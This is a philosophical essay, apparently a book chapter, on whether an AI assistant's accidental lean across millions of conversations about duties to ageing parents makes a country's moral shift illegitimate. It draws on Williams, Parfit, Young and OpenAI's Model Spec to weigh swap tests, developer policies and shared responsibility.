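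An assistant might also weaken contention without changing anyone's opinion. A daughter who would once have shouted at her brothers may instead tell the assistant how exhausted she is, feel calmer and say nothing to them. The conversation is honest and perhaps kind, but the brothers, who could share the work, never hear her complaint. Nobody knows how common this is, but if it is common, a country could lose much of its evidence about which rules people can live with.

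The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a comment on an essay by Anderson, notes that social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive. Some people affected by a rule, such as a parent with advanced dementia, can't take part in a movement at all. A loud protest therefore shows that somebody rejects a rule but not that the rule is unfair, and silence from frail parents shows very little.

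### Acceptance that power produced

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the philosopher Bernard Williams endorses what he calls the critical theory principle. According to this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for someone's power over them "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" in question. For example, if a government makes every child attend schools that teach its right to rule, the pupils' later agreement is no evidence that it has that right. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) describes the fault as circular reasoning, because the government relies on its power to justify that same power.

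Applying the principle means finding out why people accept something. Williams admitted that it is difficult to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, explains the idea by asking whether people would still have accepted their rulers if the rulers had not been able to use force on them. Nobody can observe the answer directly, though people who have left the country or outlived the regime may offer some evidence.

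Taken strictly, the principle hardly applies to the new majority, because the assistant coerces no one and a view about ageing parents doesn't justify anybody's power over the assistant's users. The principle may count more against the old view. A daughter might accept the duty while living in her parents' house, with nowhere else to go. Her acceptance is suspect if her parents cite it as proof that the arrangement is fair. It would be more convincing if she still accepted the duty once she had her own home and income.

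The principle matters more when people judge the assistant itself. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of adults are happy for one assistant to advise most of the country. If they formed this opinion mainly by asking the assistant, the survey is poor evidence that the arrangement is acceptable. It would be better evidence if they had also heard from critics, or if people who had given up the assistant for a year felt the same way. This extends the principle from coercion to influence.

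Williams had already stated a broader version in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which Aytac quotes. If someone learns that the "sole reason" she accepts a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it, she has no reason to keep accepting it. Because of the word "sole", this principle doesn't apply to most of the assistant's users. The woman who asked about her father can cite her job and her doubts about living with him, so the assistant's influence isn't her only reason, even if she would have weighed her reasons differently without it.

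Aytac thinks the principle condemns too much. People may accept a state's claims because its power over others has become part of their identity. Their acceptance then comes from the state's power, even though the state hasn't used that power on them. A citizen who trusts the assistant because she is proud that foreigners depend on it would be similar. Her trust may be foolish, but nobody dominates her. The principle therefore seems most useful as a reason to give people's acceptance less weight as evidence. It can't show that what they accept is false or that they are victims.

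### The swap test

The swap test, which none of these philosophers proposed, is designed for cases like the invented one. The test is to imagine the same society with only the lean reversed. If opinion would then have moved just as easily to the opposite view, the process was not tracking reasons. The reasons for and against a duty to parents are the same in both versions of the country, so they can't explain why one version rejects the duty and the other accepts it.

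The table shows three possible results for a country that starts with an even split.

| Share rejecting the duty with the actual lean | Share rejecting it with the lean reversed | What the direction of the lean decided |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | The whole shift |
| 60% | 48% | Which side has the majority, though opinion moved further one way than the other |
| 80% | 76% | Only the size of the majority |

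The top row is a clear failure. In the middle row, opinion moved ten points in one direction but only two in the other. The average of the two results is 54%, so four points of the ten-point shift do not depend on which way the assistant leaned, and the other six do. South Korea is probably closest to the bottom row. Opinion there changed a lot, mostly before chat assistants, so a slight lean in either direction was unlikely to change which side was larger.

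In the invented case, opinion would have stayed near an even split without the lean, but the test also requires knowing what a reversed lean would have done, which the description leaves out. If a reversed lean would have produced a majority for the duty, the shift fails the test. If it would have had almost no effect, people were responding to something besides the direction of the lean.

Defenders of the acts-only view asked for a fault in the process that is not a fault in any conversation, and the swap test can identify one. In both versions of the country, each person may have responded sensibly to the true things she heard. But an arbitrary tilt, the same for everyone, determined which of those things stood out and therefore what the country came to think. This verdict doesn't depend on disliking the result, because the opposite majority would fail the test for the same reason.

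A defender could answer that people can respond only to the reasons they meet, and that luck always decides which ones they meet. Someone raised in a religious village would probably hold different views if she had grown up elsewhere. That is true, and many inherited moral views would fail a swap test. Given this objection, failing the test is a reason to hold a view less confidently and keep the question open, but not to treat everyone who holds it as a dupe. Still, people have less reason to complain about bad luck than about a bias that someone could have found and removed.

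Passing the test is only limited evidence, because self-interest can also produce a difference between the two responses. People of working age, for example, might welcome a lean against the duty and resist a lean in favour of it because the first suits them. The persuader can also cause a difference if it is more convincing on the side it already favours, as Frantzi and colleagues' chatbot may have been.

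Researchers could run a small version of the test by randomly assigning users to opposite leans. To include the replies of priests, newspapers and relatives, they would have to vary the lean between whole towns and wait years. Justice Everywhere reports that Kitcher liked the idea of using technology for social experiments in moral inquiry, provided that every participant gave informed consent. Informed consent could distort the results here, because people who know about a lean may correct for it. Researchers could compromise by telling everyone that half the towns have one lean and half have the other, without revealing which towns have which.

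The researchers would also have to decide what counts as the opposite lean. Reversing the order of considerations is easy, for example by putting the father's loneliness before the daughter's career, but a lean in which considerations the assistant chooses to raise has no exact opposite. The two versions should match in features such as length and emphasis. If researchers matched them by how far they moved people, the effects would be equal by design and every process would fail.

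### Shame, honour and pressure

Some changes that almost everyone now approves of came about in ways that look worse than anything the assistant did. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied the end of duelling among British gentlemen, footbinding among the Chinese elite and slavery in the British Empire. He found that the arguments against each practice were well known before it ended, and that people were not "bowled over by new moral arguments" (quoted in Barnes & Noble's *The Honor Code*). The Church had long considered duelling immoral, and Enlightenment philosophers had considered it irrational (The Independent's *The Honour Code*). States across Europe had also made it a crime.

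Appiah argues that the crucial change was in people's ideas of honour, which he defines as an entitlement to respect. A practice once essential to a gentleman's or a mandarin's honour became a source of shame. Reviewers question how much this explains. The New York Review of Books is wary of attributing any major historical event to a single cause, and New Humanist suggests that Appiah underrates economic interests and religion. But neither review claims that better arguments were enough.

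Honour by itself would fail the swap test. According to *Review of THE HONOR CODE*, honour sustained each practice for centuries and then helped end it within decades. A father who left his daughter's feet unbound only because he feared ridicule might have bound them for the same reason a generation earlier.

The test applies to the whole process, however, and shame may have removed an obstacle that had stopped people from acting on reasons they already knew. One way to check is to ask whether an equally strong campaign could have revived the practice after people had lived without it. Few would expect such a campaign to revive footbinding. Slavery provides a rough natural experiment, because its defenders had great wealth and wrote at length in its favour, yet opinion eventually turned against them. The result is hard to interpret because it took a war to end slavery in the United States.

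Even if these processes were good, that wouldn't excuse the bad acts within them. Like the voter who heard a canvasser's lie, a man whom campaigners humiliated with a false story has a complaint against them, even if it doesn't undo the result. The quality of the whole process affects only how much such an act damages the legitimacy of the result.

Other acts look bad only when considered in isolation. Anderson mentions enslaved people who killed and roasted a plantation's pig. That would be theft in a society with fair courts and fair wages. But the law treated these people as property and gave them no fair way to object, so they were justified in using other means. The unfair process justifies the act, and this justification weakens as people gain votes and a hearing.

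Pressure can also bring complaints into a debate or keep them out. Anderson recalls that Northern businesses pressed for desegregation in Southern department stores because the televised violence against civil rights protesters was making them look bad. Their motive wasn't noble, but the pressure forced people to deal with a complaint they had ignored. In the invented country, campaigners might do the same by shaming a minister who closed day centres for the elderly without visiting one. If they shamed a woman who can no longer lift her father out of the bath, she might stop telling anyone that she can't cope, and the debate would lose what she knows.

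A developer that deliberately tilted its assistant towards a cause it believed was just could not fairly compare itself to the abolitionists, even if its cause were as good as theirs. The enslaved people and protesters in Anderson's examples had little power and few other ways to make themselves heard. A company that advises most of a country has plenty of both, and it could publish its arguments under its own name.

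### Baselines and judges

People may approve of how a society changed its moral views simply because they like the result. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, raises a version of this problem for the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who holds that a change is progress if it comes about through a process of learning and problem-solving. Supporters of right-wing movements could say that experience has taught them to restrict immigration. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong, but he explains why by appealing to facts and moral values, not to how they reached their view. People will likewise disagree about whether the change in the invented country was a case of learning, depending on whether they focus on what daughters had been giving up or on what parents deserve.

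Fuerstein prefers an approach based on Dewey, which counts a change as progress if it leaves people more satisfied with their society after they have deliberated with good information and sympathy for others. This standard explicitly includes outcomes, so applying it here would involve asking parents and carers how they felt about the new arrangements some years later. But if they had spent those years discussing their feelings with the same assistant, Williams's principle would give some reason to discount their answers.

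Other evidence is less open to this problem. Researchers can find out whether pensioners were heard, or how people respond to a reversed lean, without deciding what children owe. But no standard is neutral between all values. Fuerstein suspects that the very idea of progress depends on certain liberal commitments. One is Kitcher's requirement, as *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* describes it, that participants regard one another as equals. In some traditions, children owe their parents deference as well as care. Counting a son's opinion as much as his father's in a debate already means rejecting part of that duty. A process-level standard can probably be neutral on most of a moral question, but anyone who proposes one should make clear where it isn't.

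Every verdict also depends on a baseline, the alternative with which critics compare what happened. They might compare the invented country with its own past, when families and priests did most of the influencing, or with a present without the assistant, in which people ask a search engine instead. They might also compare it with a country that has a perfectly balanced assistant, but then they would have to decide what balance is. The swap test avoids this last problem because it needs no neutral midpoint, but for the same reason it can't show what the country would think under fair conditions. The 54% average in the middle row of the table isn't necessarily the country's real opinion, because opinion could have settled elsewhere if everyone had heard both versions of the assistant and argued about them.

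Whoever applies these standards gains power too. A commission that could declare a majority illegitimate might influence public opinion more than the assistant does, and political parties would soon fight to control it. Anyone can check a report that no pensioners' group had a hearing, but a finding that daughters suffer from false consciousness is much harder to contest, because the commission can treat their denials as a symptom. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* holds that we diagnose the extreme form only in hindsight, which is a good reason not to let officials diagnose it now. A commission would be less dangerous if it could publish its findings and call for further debate but had no authority over the result.

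Demands for a better process can also protect whatever people already do. Condorcet's gradual plan would have left people enslaved for decades while their owners adjusted. If the invented country refused to change its home care policy until it had held an ideal conversation, the people who do badly under the present policy would keep doing badly in the meantime.

Critics should therefore apply each standard as strictly to the old view as to the new one. If threats and family pressure kept the duty in place and a lean then undermined it, neither side can claim the benefit of the doubt. The country would do better to reopen the question than to try to restore the even split, and to include the frail parents and carers who had little say in either process. In the meantime, it would do better to choose home care policies it can easily reverse.

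## Treating a model's behaviour as one choice, and who answers for it

A country that found fault with how its moral views had changed would still have to decide who should put things right. In the invented country, the obvious candidate is the one company that determines how the assistant answers everybody. Defenders of the developer-policy position treat the company's choice of deployment policy as a single act, which people can judge like any other. But the policy's effects are the combined effects of all the conversations, so judging it also means looking at what happened to the country.

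Young's examples of structural injustice contain no such act. Sandy could not find a flat she could afford, and no single landlord could have housed everyone in her position by behaving differently. In a passage that Wolff quotes in Browne and McKeown's collection, Young describes a social structure as the "accumulated outcomes of the actions of the masses of individuals", who pursue their own projects and often don't coordinate. Wolff also mentions her example of traffic gridlock, in which drivers together produce the opposite of what each wants. Staying at home takes only one car out of the jam, so a driver has much less influence over the result than a developer that changes six million conversations by retraining its assistant.

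The policy can be called an act because people in a company, unlike drivers in a traffic jam, have procedures for deciding things together, and some of them can delay a release or withdraw a product. This may still seem artificial, since engineers choose the training data, raters prefer certain answers and a manager approves the release, and perhaps none of them thinks about ageing parents. But we hold a drug company responsible for a side effect that none of its chemists intended, particularly if the company never tested for it. A developer can be responsible in the same way for a lean in its model's answers.

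This also helps explain why the woman's aunt may say exactly what the assistant says. The aunt has a settled way of answering such questions too, but only a few relatives ask her. The developer's policy shapes millions of conversations, so the developer has more reason to find out what effects its policy has.

### The excuse that each effect was tiny

The developer could reply that its assistant hardly affected anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked excuses of this kind in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake is to think that effects nobody could notice can't make an act wrong. Another is to consider only what each act does by itself and ignore what a set of acts does together.

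In a well-known case of Parfit's, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, and each victim has a machine that causes pain. Turning a machine's switch once makes no difference that the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause agony. Each torturer used to turn one victim's switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. After all of them have done so, the victims suffer as much as before, yet each torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

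Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" act as wrongly as before, and he offered two explanations. The first is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of suffering to a thousand lives, and these amounts may add up to something as bad as agony for one person. This assumes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which some philosophers deny. The second, which avoids that assumption, is that an act may be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

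The developer's position is simpler than that of Parfit's harmless torturers. If the country is the victim, each conversation corresponds to one turn of the switch, and the same company makes all six million turns. In the old days, each torturer likewise made every turn on a single victim, and nobody would have accepted the excuse that no single turn hurt. Critics therefore need Parfit's principle about sets of acts only when several companies contribute to the result.

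But the comparison has a serious weakness, because agony is bad however it comes about, whereas a country that gives up a belief in a duty to parents may have moved to a better view. Parfit's arguments rule out the excuse that each effect was tiny, but they don't show that the total effect is harmful. A critic might say it is harmful because an accidental tilt settled a question people could have settled for themselves. An acts-only defender can accept everything Parfit says about torture and still reply that people did settle it for themselves, one conversation at a time. So the developer-policy view identifies who should answer a complaint about the total effect, but not whether the complaint is justified.

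The philosopher Julia Nefsky raises a different problem for principles like Parfit's. Suppose one torturer stays home and the victims feel no better. Telling him that he would have been part of a harmful set doesn't explain what he achieves by staying away. It might show that taking part would be unfair or make him complicit, but these reasons have little to do with relieving anyone's pain.

Her objection works against anyone who blames a single conversation for what happened to the country. If the assistant had given the woman a balanced answer but kept leaning in its answers to everyone else, the new majority would still have formed. So any reason to answer her differently must concern her, not the country. But the objection fails against a developer that runs the only assistant, because changing its policy changes every conversation. On the assumptions of the invented case, a balanced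 policy would have kept opinion near an even split.

Another philosopher, Shelly Kagan, argued that when many acts together cause harm, at least some of them must make a difference. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Each customer has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, an average of one bird per purchase. Nefsky replied that some harms have no trigger, since there may be no single turn of a switch at which a victim's pain gets worse. In the invented country, a referendum on home care has an exact threshold, so each changed vote has a small chance of deciding it, but no particular conversation makes the neighbours stop asking why a widower with three children lives alone.

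### Four policies

Once researchers publish an audit of the assistant, the developer can no longer say it didn't know about the lean, so leaving the lean in place becomes a decision. The table compares four policies the developer could adopt.

| Policy | What the woman would hear | Likely influence on the country |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lean | Arguments on both sides, usually with her career first | A slight, steady push against the duty |
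| Present balanced cases | Both sides at similar strength, in random order | A pull towards an even split, and towards thinking that there are only two answers |
| Decline to give a verdict | Considerations without a conclusion, or no answer at all | Depends on which considerations remain and whom people ask instead |
| Reflect existing opinion | Each view in proportion to how many people hold it | A pull towards what people already think |

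A developer might keep the lean because it believes the lean is right. If the reasons favour a daughter's freedom, an answer that treats the two sides as equal could mislead her. Newspaper columnists rely on much the same argument. But here the lean arose by accident, so the developer would be justifying something it never decided to do. It would also have to explain why its judgement should reach six million people who came for advice. If it would rather not announce the lean and defend it in public, it probably shouldn't keep it.

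If the model instead presents a balanced case for each side, a coin toss can settle which comes first, but other imbalances are harder to remove. An answer can give each side a hundred words and still use a vivid example for only one of them. If the developer adjusts the two cases until they persuade users equally, it may have to weaken the better argument or embellish the worse one. A two-sided answer can also leave out other possibilities, such as that the woman's brothers should do their share or that the state should pay. And on a question where 80% of people agree for good reasons, presenting the sides as equals could move opinion towards a split that nobody's reasoning supports. The developer would therefore need to list questions to exempt from balance, and choosing them is also a way of influencing users.

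Declining to give a verdict might change little, because the invented assistant already sets out both sides and its lean comes from order and emphasis. Refusing to discuss the duty at all would remove the lean, but the woman would also lose the assistant's help. She might then turn to a rival assistant with a stronger lean, or ask nobody and do what families on her street usually do. Refusal therefore tends to favour existing customs, although it could also lead some people to talk to their parents again.

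Reflecting existing opinion can slow moral change, although it looks the most modest policy because the developer adds no view of its own. Suppose that, without an assistant, ordinary discussion would gradually raise the share of people who reject the duty from 50% to 60%, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each year. The share would pass 55% in the seventh year. Now add an assistant that presents the country as evenly split and pulls opinion a tenth of the way back to 50% each year. The two effects balance at 55%, so the share approaches that figure but never passes it. If the developer instead updates its figures every year from surveys that are five years old, the share still approaches 60% but doesn't pass 55% until the tenth year.

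A pull of a tenth is far stronger than the persuasion experiments suggest. With a pull of a hundredth, opinion would settle at about 59% even if the developer never updated its figures, so the policy would delay change a little but wouldn't freeze it. The effect could be more serious for a view that hardly anybody holds yet, since reformers with 2% support would get about one sentence in fifty. The developer must also choose whose opinion to reflect, and the country, the woman's village and the world might all give different answers. If an earlier lean has already produced a 60–40 majority, an assistant that accurately reports 60–40 helps to preserve the result of that lean.

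All of these policies influence people, so none is neutral. To meet its responsibility, the developer has to choose a policy whose effects it can justify to people on both sides, and then check what the policy does. The swap test would help with this check. For a question that divides the country evenly, presenting balanced cases seems easiest to defend, especially if the assistant also suggests that the woman ask her father what he wants.

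### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's published rules for its models combine several of these policies. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models never to steer a user to pursue an agenda of their own, and counted selective emphasis as a form of steering. On moral questions such as euthanasia, a model should generally describe relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. OpenAI explained that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

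Where people disagreed, models were to present the strongest arguments for each position. They were also to give each position attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. For factual questions, evidence can largely determine those proportions. It settles much less about what children owe their parents, so acceptance would count for more, and answers would reflect existing opinion more closely. In the invented country, each side would get about half of an answer. In South Korea, where only about a fifth of people now agree that children should support their parents, defenders of the duty might get a fifth.

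The exception for human rights raises a similar issue. Almost everyone now agrees that slavery violates them, but in Condorcet's day people were still arguing about whether it did. An assistant of the time that took a stance only where opinion was settled would have left abolitionists to make their own case. However, OpenAI wrote that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself an agenda, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

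OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Human agency is one of the new version's five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

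Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and app makers can explicitly ask a model to take a perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear. This rules out tailoring answers to each user's presumed opinions. If the woman's earlier chats suggested that she wanted permission to say no to her father, the assistant shouldn't tilt its answer to please her.

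Objectivity and agency can conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants or "what future society should choose". In the same passage, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences she has overlooked, and to help her reflect on them when appropriate. That is good advice, but the woman could have overlooked either the harm to her career or the fact that her father once gave up his own job to raise her, and the lean came from choosing which to mention.

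Several of OpenAI's rules come close to covering a model's combined influence on many users. Its red lines, which Mowshowitz says have not changed, forbid using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. But nobody uses the invented assistant to manipulate anyone, and an unnoticed lean isn't a private decision about the future of society. The rule against steering doesn't clearly apply either, because an accidental habit of emphasis serves no agenda. The value of minimising harm may be the most promising basis for covering this influence, since Newsroom America describes it as including accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. OpenAI could read that to include the combined effect of many answers. Still, none of these rules sets a standard for the combined effect of millions of fair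 answers.

OpenAI's system of defaults also lets other companies change how a model answers, so no single company sets its answers for everyone. In an example from the 2025 version, an app maker tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know. A chain of care homes could likewise build a family advice app that leans against caring for parents at home. The chain would be responsible for choosing that lean, and the model's supplier for allowing it. OpenAI was stricter about ChatGPT itself, where models had to keep third parties' customisation from introducing biases that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

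A published rule doesn't guarantee a particular result. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. The company is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. In March 2026, OpenAI described its aim as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". People in the invented country could comment on a rule about objectivity, but they could say much more if they also knew which way the assistant's answers leaned.

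### When no one planned the common lean

Suppose ten companies each serve a tenth of the invented country, and all ten assistants lean slightly against the duty. The earlier comparisons of real models suggest that some shared lean is likely. If the combined shift is three percentage points, each company accounts for 0.3 of a point, or about 30,000 adults. Any one company can say that the other nine would have moved opinion by 2.7 points without it.

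These companies are in much the same position as Parfit's harmless torturers, and Nefsky's objection now has more force. Changing 30,000 minds matters, but it may not alter which side has the majority. Nefsky answers that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. Roughly, the act helps if, at the time, the result could still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A company that corrects its lean while its rivals are still deciding can therefore help keep the country's debate open, even if the majority turns out the same. Its contribution looks more pointless if the other nine have firmly refused to change.

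The developer-policy view lets us ask each company to examine its own assistant's answers, but it can't explain why all ten assistants leaned the same way, because nobody chose the shared lean. Similar training may explain some of the pattern, and the market can also sustain it. Wolff observes that structures typically last by rewarding behaviour that reinforces them and punishing behaviour that would undermine them. If users enjoy answers that lean this way, the first company to correct its assistant may lose customers to the other nine.

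Young developed the social connection model for situations like this. Her main example was the clothing industry, where shoppers, retailers, brands and factory owners all contribute to terrible conditions for workers, often while under pressure themselves. Under the usual model of responsibility, which she called the liability model, we look back to find who caused a harm and whether they were at fault. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes behind an injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to change those processes. Sharing this responsibility doesn't make a person guilty, and people can meet it only by acting with others.

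The model applies to injustices, and people may disagree about whether the common lean is one. Wolff offers a way to avoid this problem. In one of his examples, households burn fallen wood from a forest and together pollute the air. Nobody profits from the smoke and perhaps nobody suffers an injustice, but he thinks society still has strong reason to act. Likewise, the people of the invented country could agree to do something about ten assistants that lean alike without first agreeing that they have been wronged.

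Young suggested four considerations for deciding what each person or organisation should do: power, privilege, interest and the capacity for joint action. The companies have by far the most power over the lean. Each could test its assistant on the same contested questions, publish the results and correct what it can't defend. Their engineers and raters have less power, but an engineer who notices that every answer starts with the career can report it, and her manager can make sure someone looks into it.

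Privilege applies to people who gain from the pattern and have the means to help change it. A well-paid daughter whose neighbours no longer expect her to take her father in has done nothing wrong by keeping her job. She could still support public funding for home care, or listen when pensioners say that the assistants misdescribe their lives.

Frail parents and their carers have the strongest interest in change. Giving them responsibility for a situation that burdens them may seem harsh, and a parent with advanced dementia can't take it on. Young included people in this position among those responsible, partly because they often understand the problem best and well-meaning outsiders may propose remedies that don't help. Pensioners' groups could point out what the model's answers leave out, but others would have to support them, for instance by paying for a carer to sit with someone's husband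 during a meeting.

Organisations that already bring people together are best able to act jointly. A university could put one set of questions to all ten assistants each year, which no user could easily do. Churches and unions could hold evenings where parents and children discuss the duty face to face. A government could require companies to give auditors access, but it would be safer not to prescribe an answer as well. An ordinary user can do less, but she can ask her brother as well as the assistant.

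One danger of joint action is that if the ten companies adopted a common standard for balanced answers, they might all share any mistake it contained. By the earlier formula, if ten equal companies have leans with a correlation of 0.3, the net lean is typically 0.61 times the size of one company's lean. If a common standard halved every lean but made them all match, the net lean would be 0.50 times that original size, only slightly lower. If the companies halved their leans without making them more alike, it would be 0.30. They would therefore do better to share tests and results than to agree on model answers.

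### Whether sharing responsibility lets the strongest off

A company with most of the market might welcome Young's model, because its lawyers could point out that responsibility belongs to everyone, including users who never asked for a second opinion. Young, as Wolff explains, worried about the opposite danger, that blaming one party tends to absolve the others. If the country fined one company for the shift, the other nine companies and everybody who had stopped discussing the question at home might carry on as before.

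But responsibility can be shared unequally. Suppose that one company has 60% of users, four others have 10% each, and all five companies' assistants lean equally in the same direction. If this combined lean would move opinion by three points, the largest company could remove 1.8 of them by correcting its own assistant, while the other four together could remove only 1.2. The largest company can't claim that its choice would have made no difference, and it doesn't need to wait for the others. By Young's criterion of power, it should act first and do most.

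Wolff agrees with several of Young's critics that she separated liability from structural injustice too sharply, because powerful companies can deliberately create structures that trap other people. He thinks this may even be true of sweatshops. McKeown, in her chapter of the same collection, distinguishes pure, avoidable and deliberate structural injustice. An injustice is avoidable if powerful agents could remedy it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going because they benefit. A common lean could start as the pure kind, when nobody can see it, and become avoidable as soon as an audit reveals it. It would become deliberate if the largest company found that the lean kept users happy and left it in place for that reason.

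Young argued in her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), that people who neglect a shared responsibility deserve criticism but not blame. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied in her foreword that someone who has a duty to act and lets years go by without acting is at fault for those years. Otherwise, people could put off their responsibility forever and never be guilty of anything.

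Nussbaum seems right about this, and her argument gives a workable rule for the invented country. Suppose researchers publish their audit in January, the largest company could correct its assistant by June, and three years later it still hasn't. Young's model can cover what happened before January, unless the company ought to have run such tests itself. From June, the company is answerable for its share of any further shift, and it can't use the inaction of its four smaller rivals as an excuse. They would be answerable too, but for much less.
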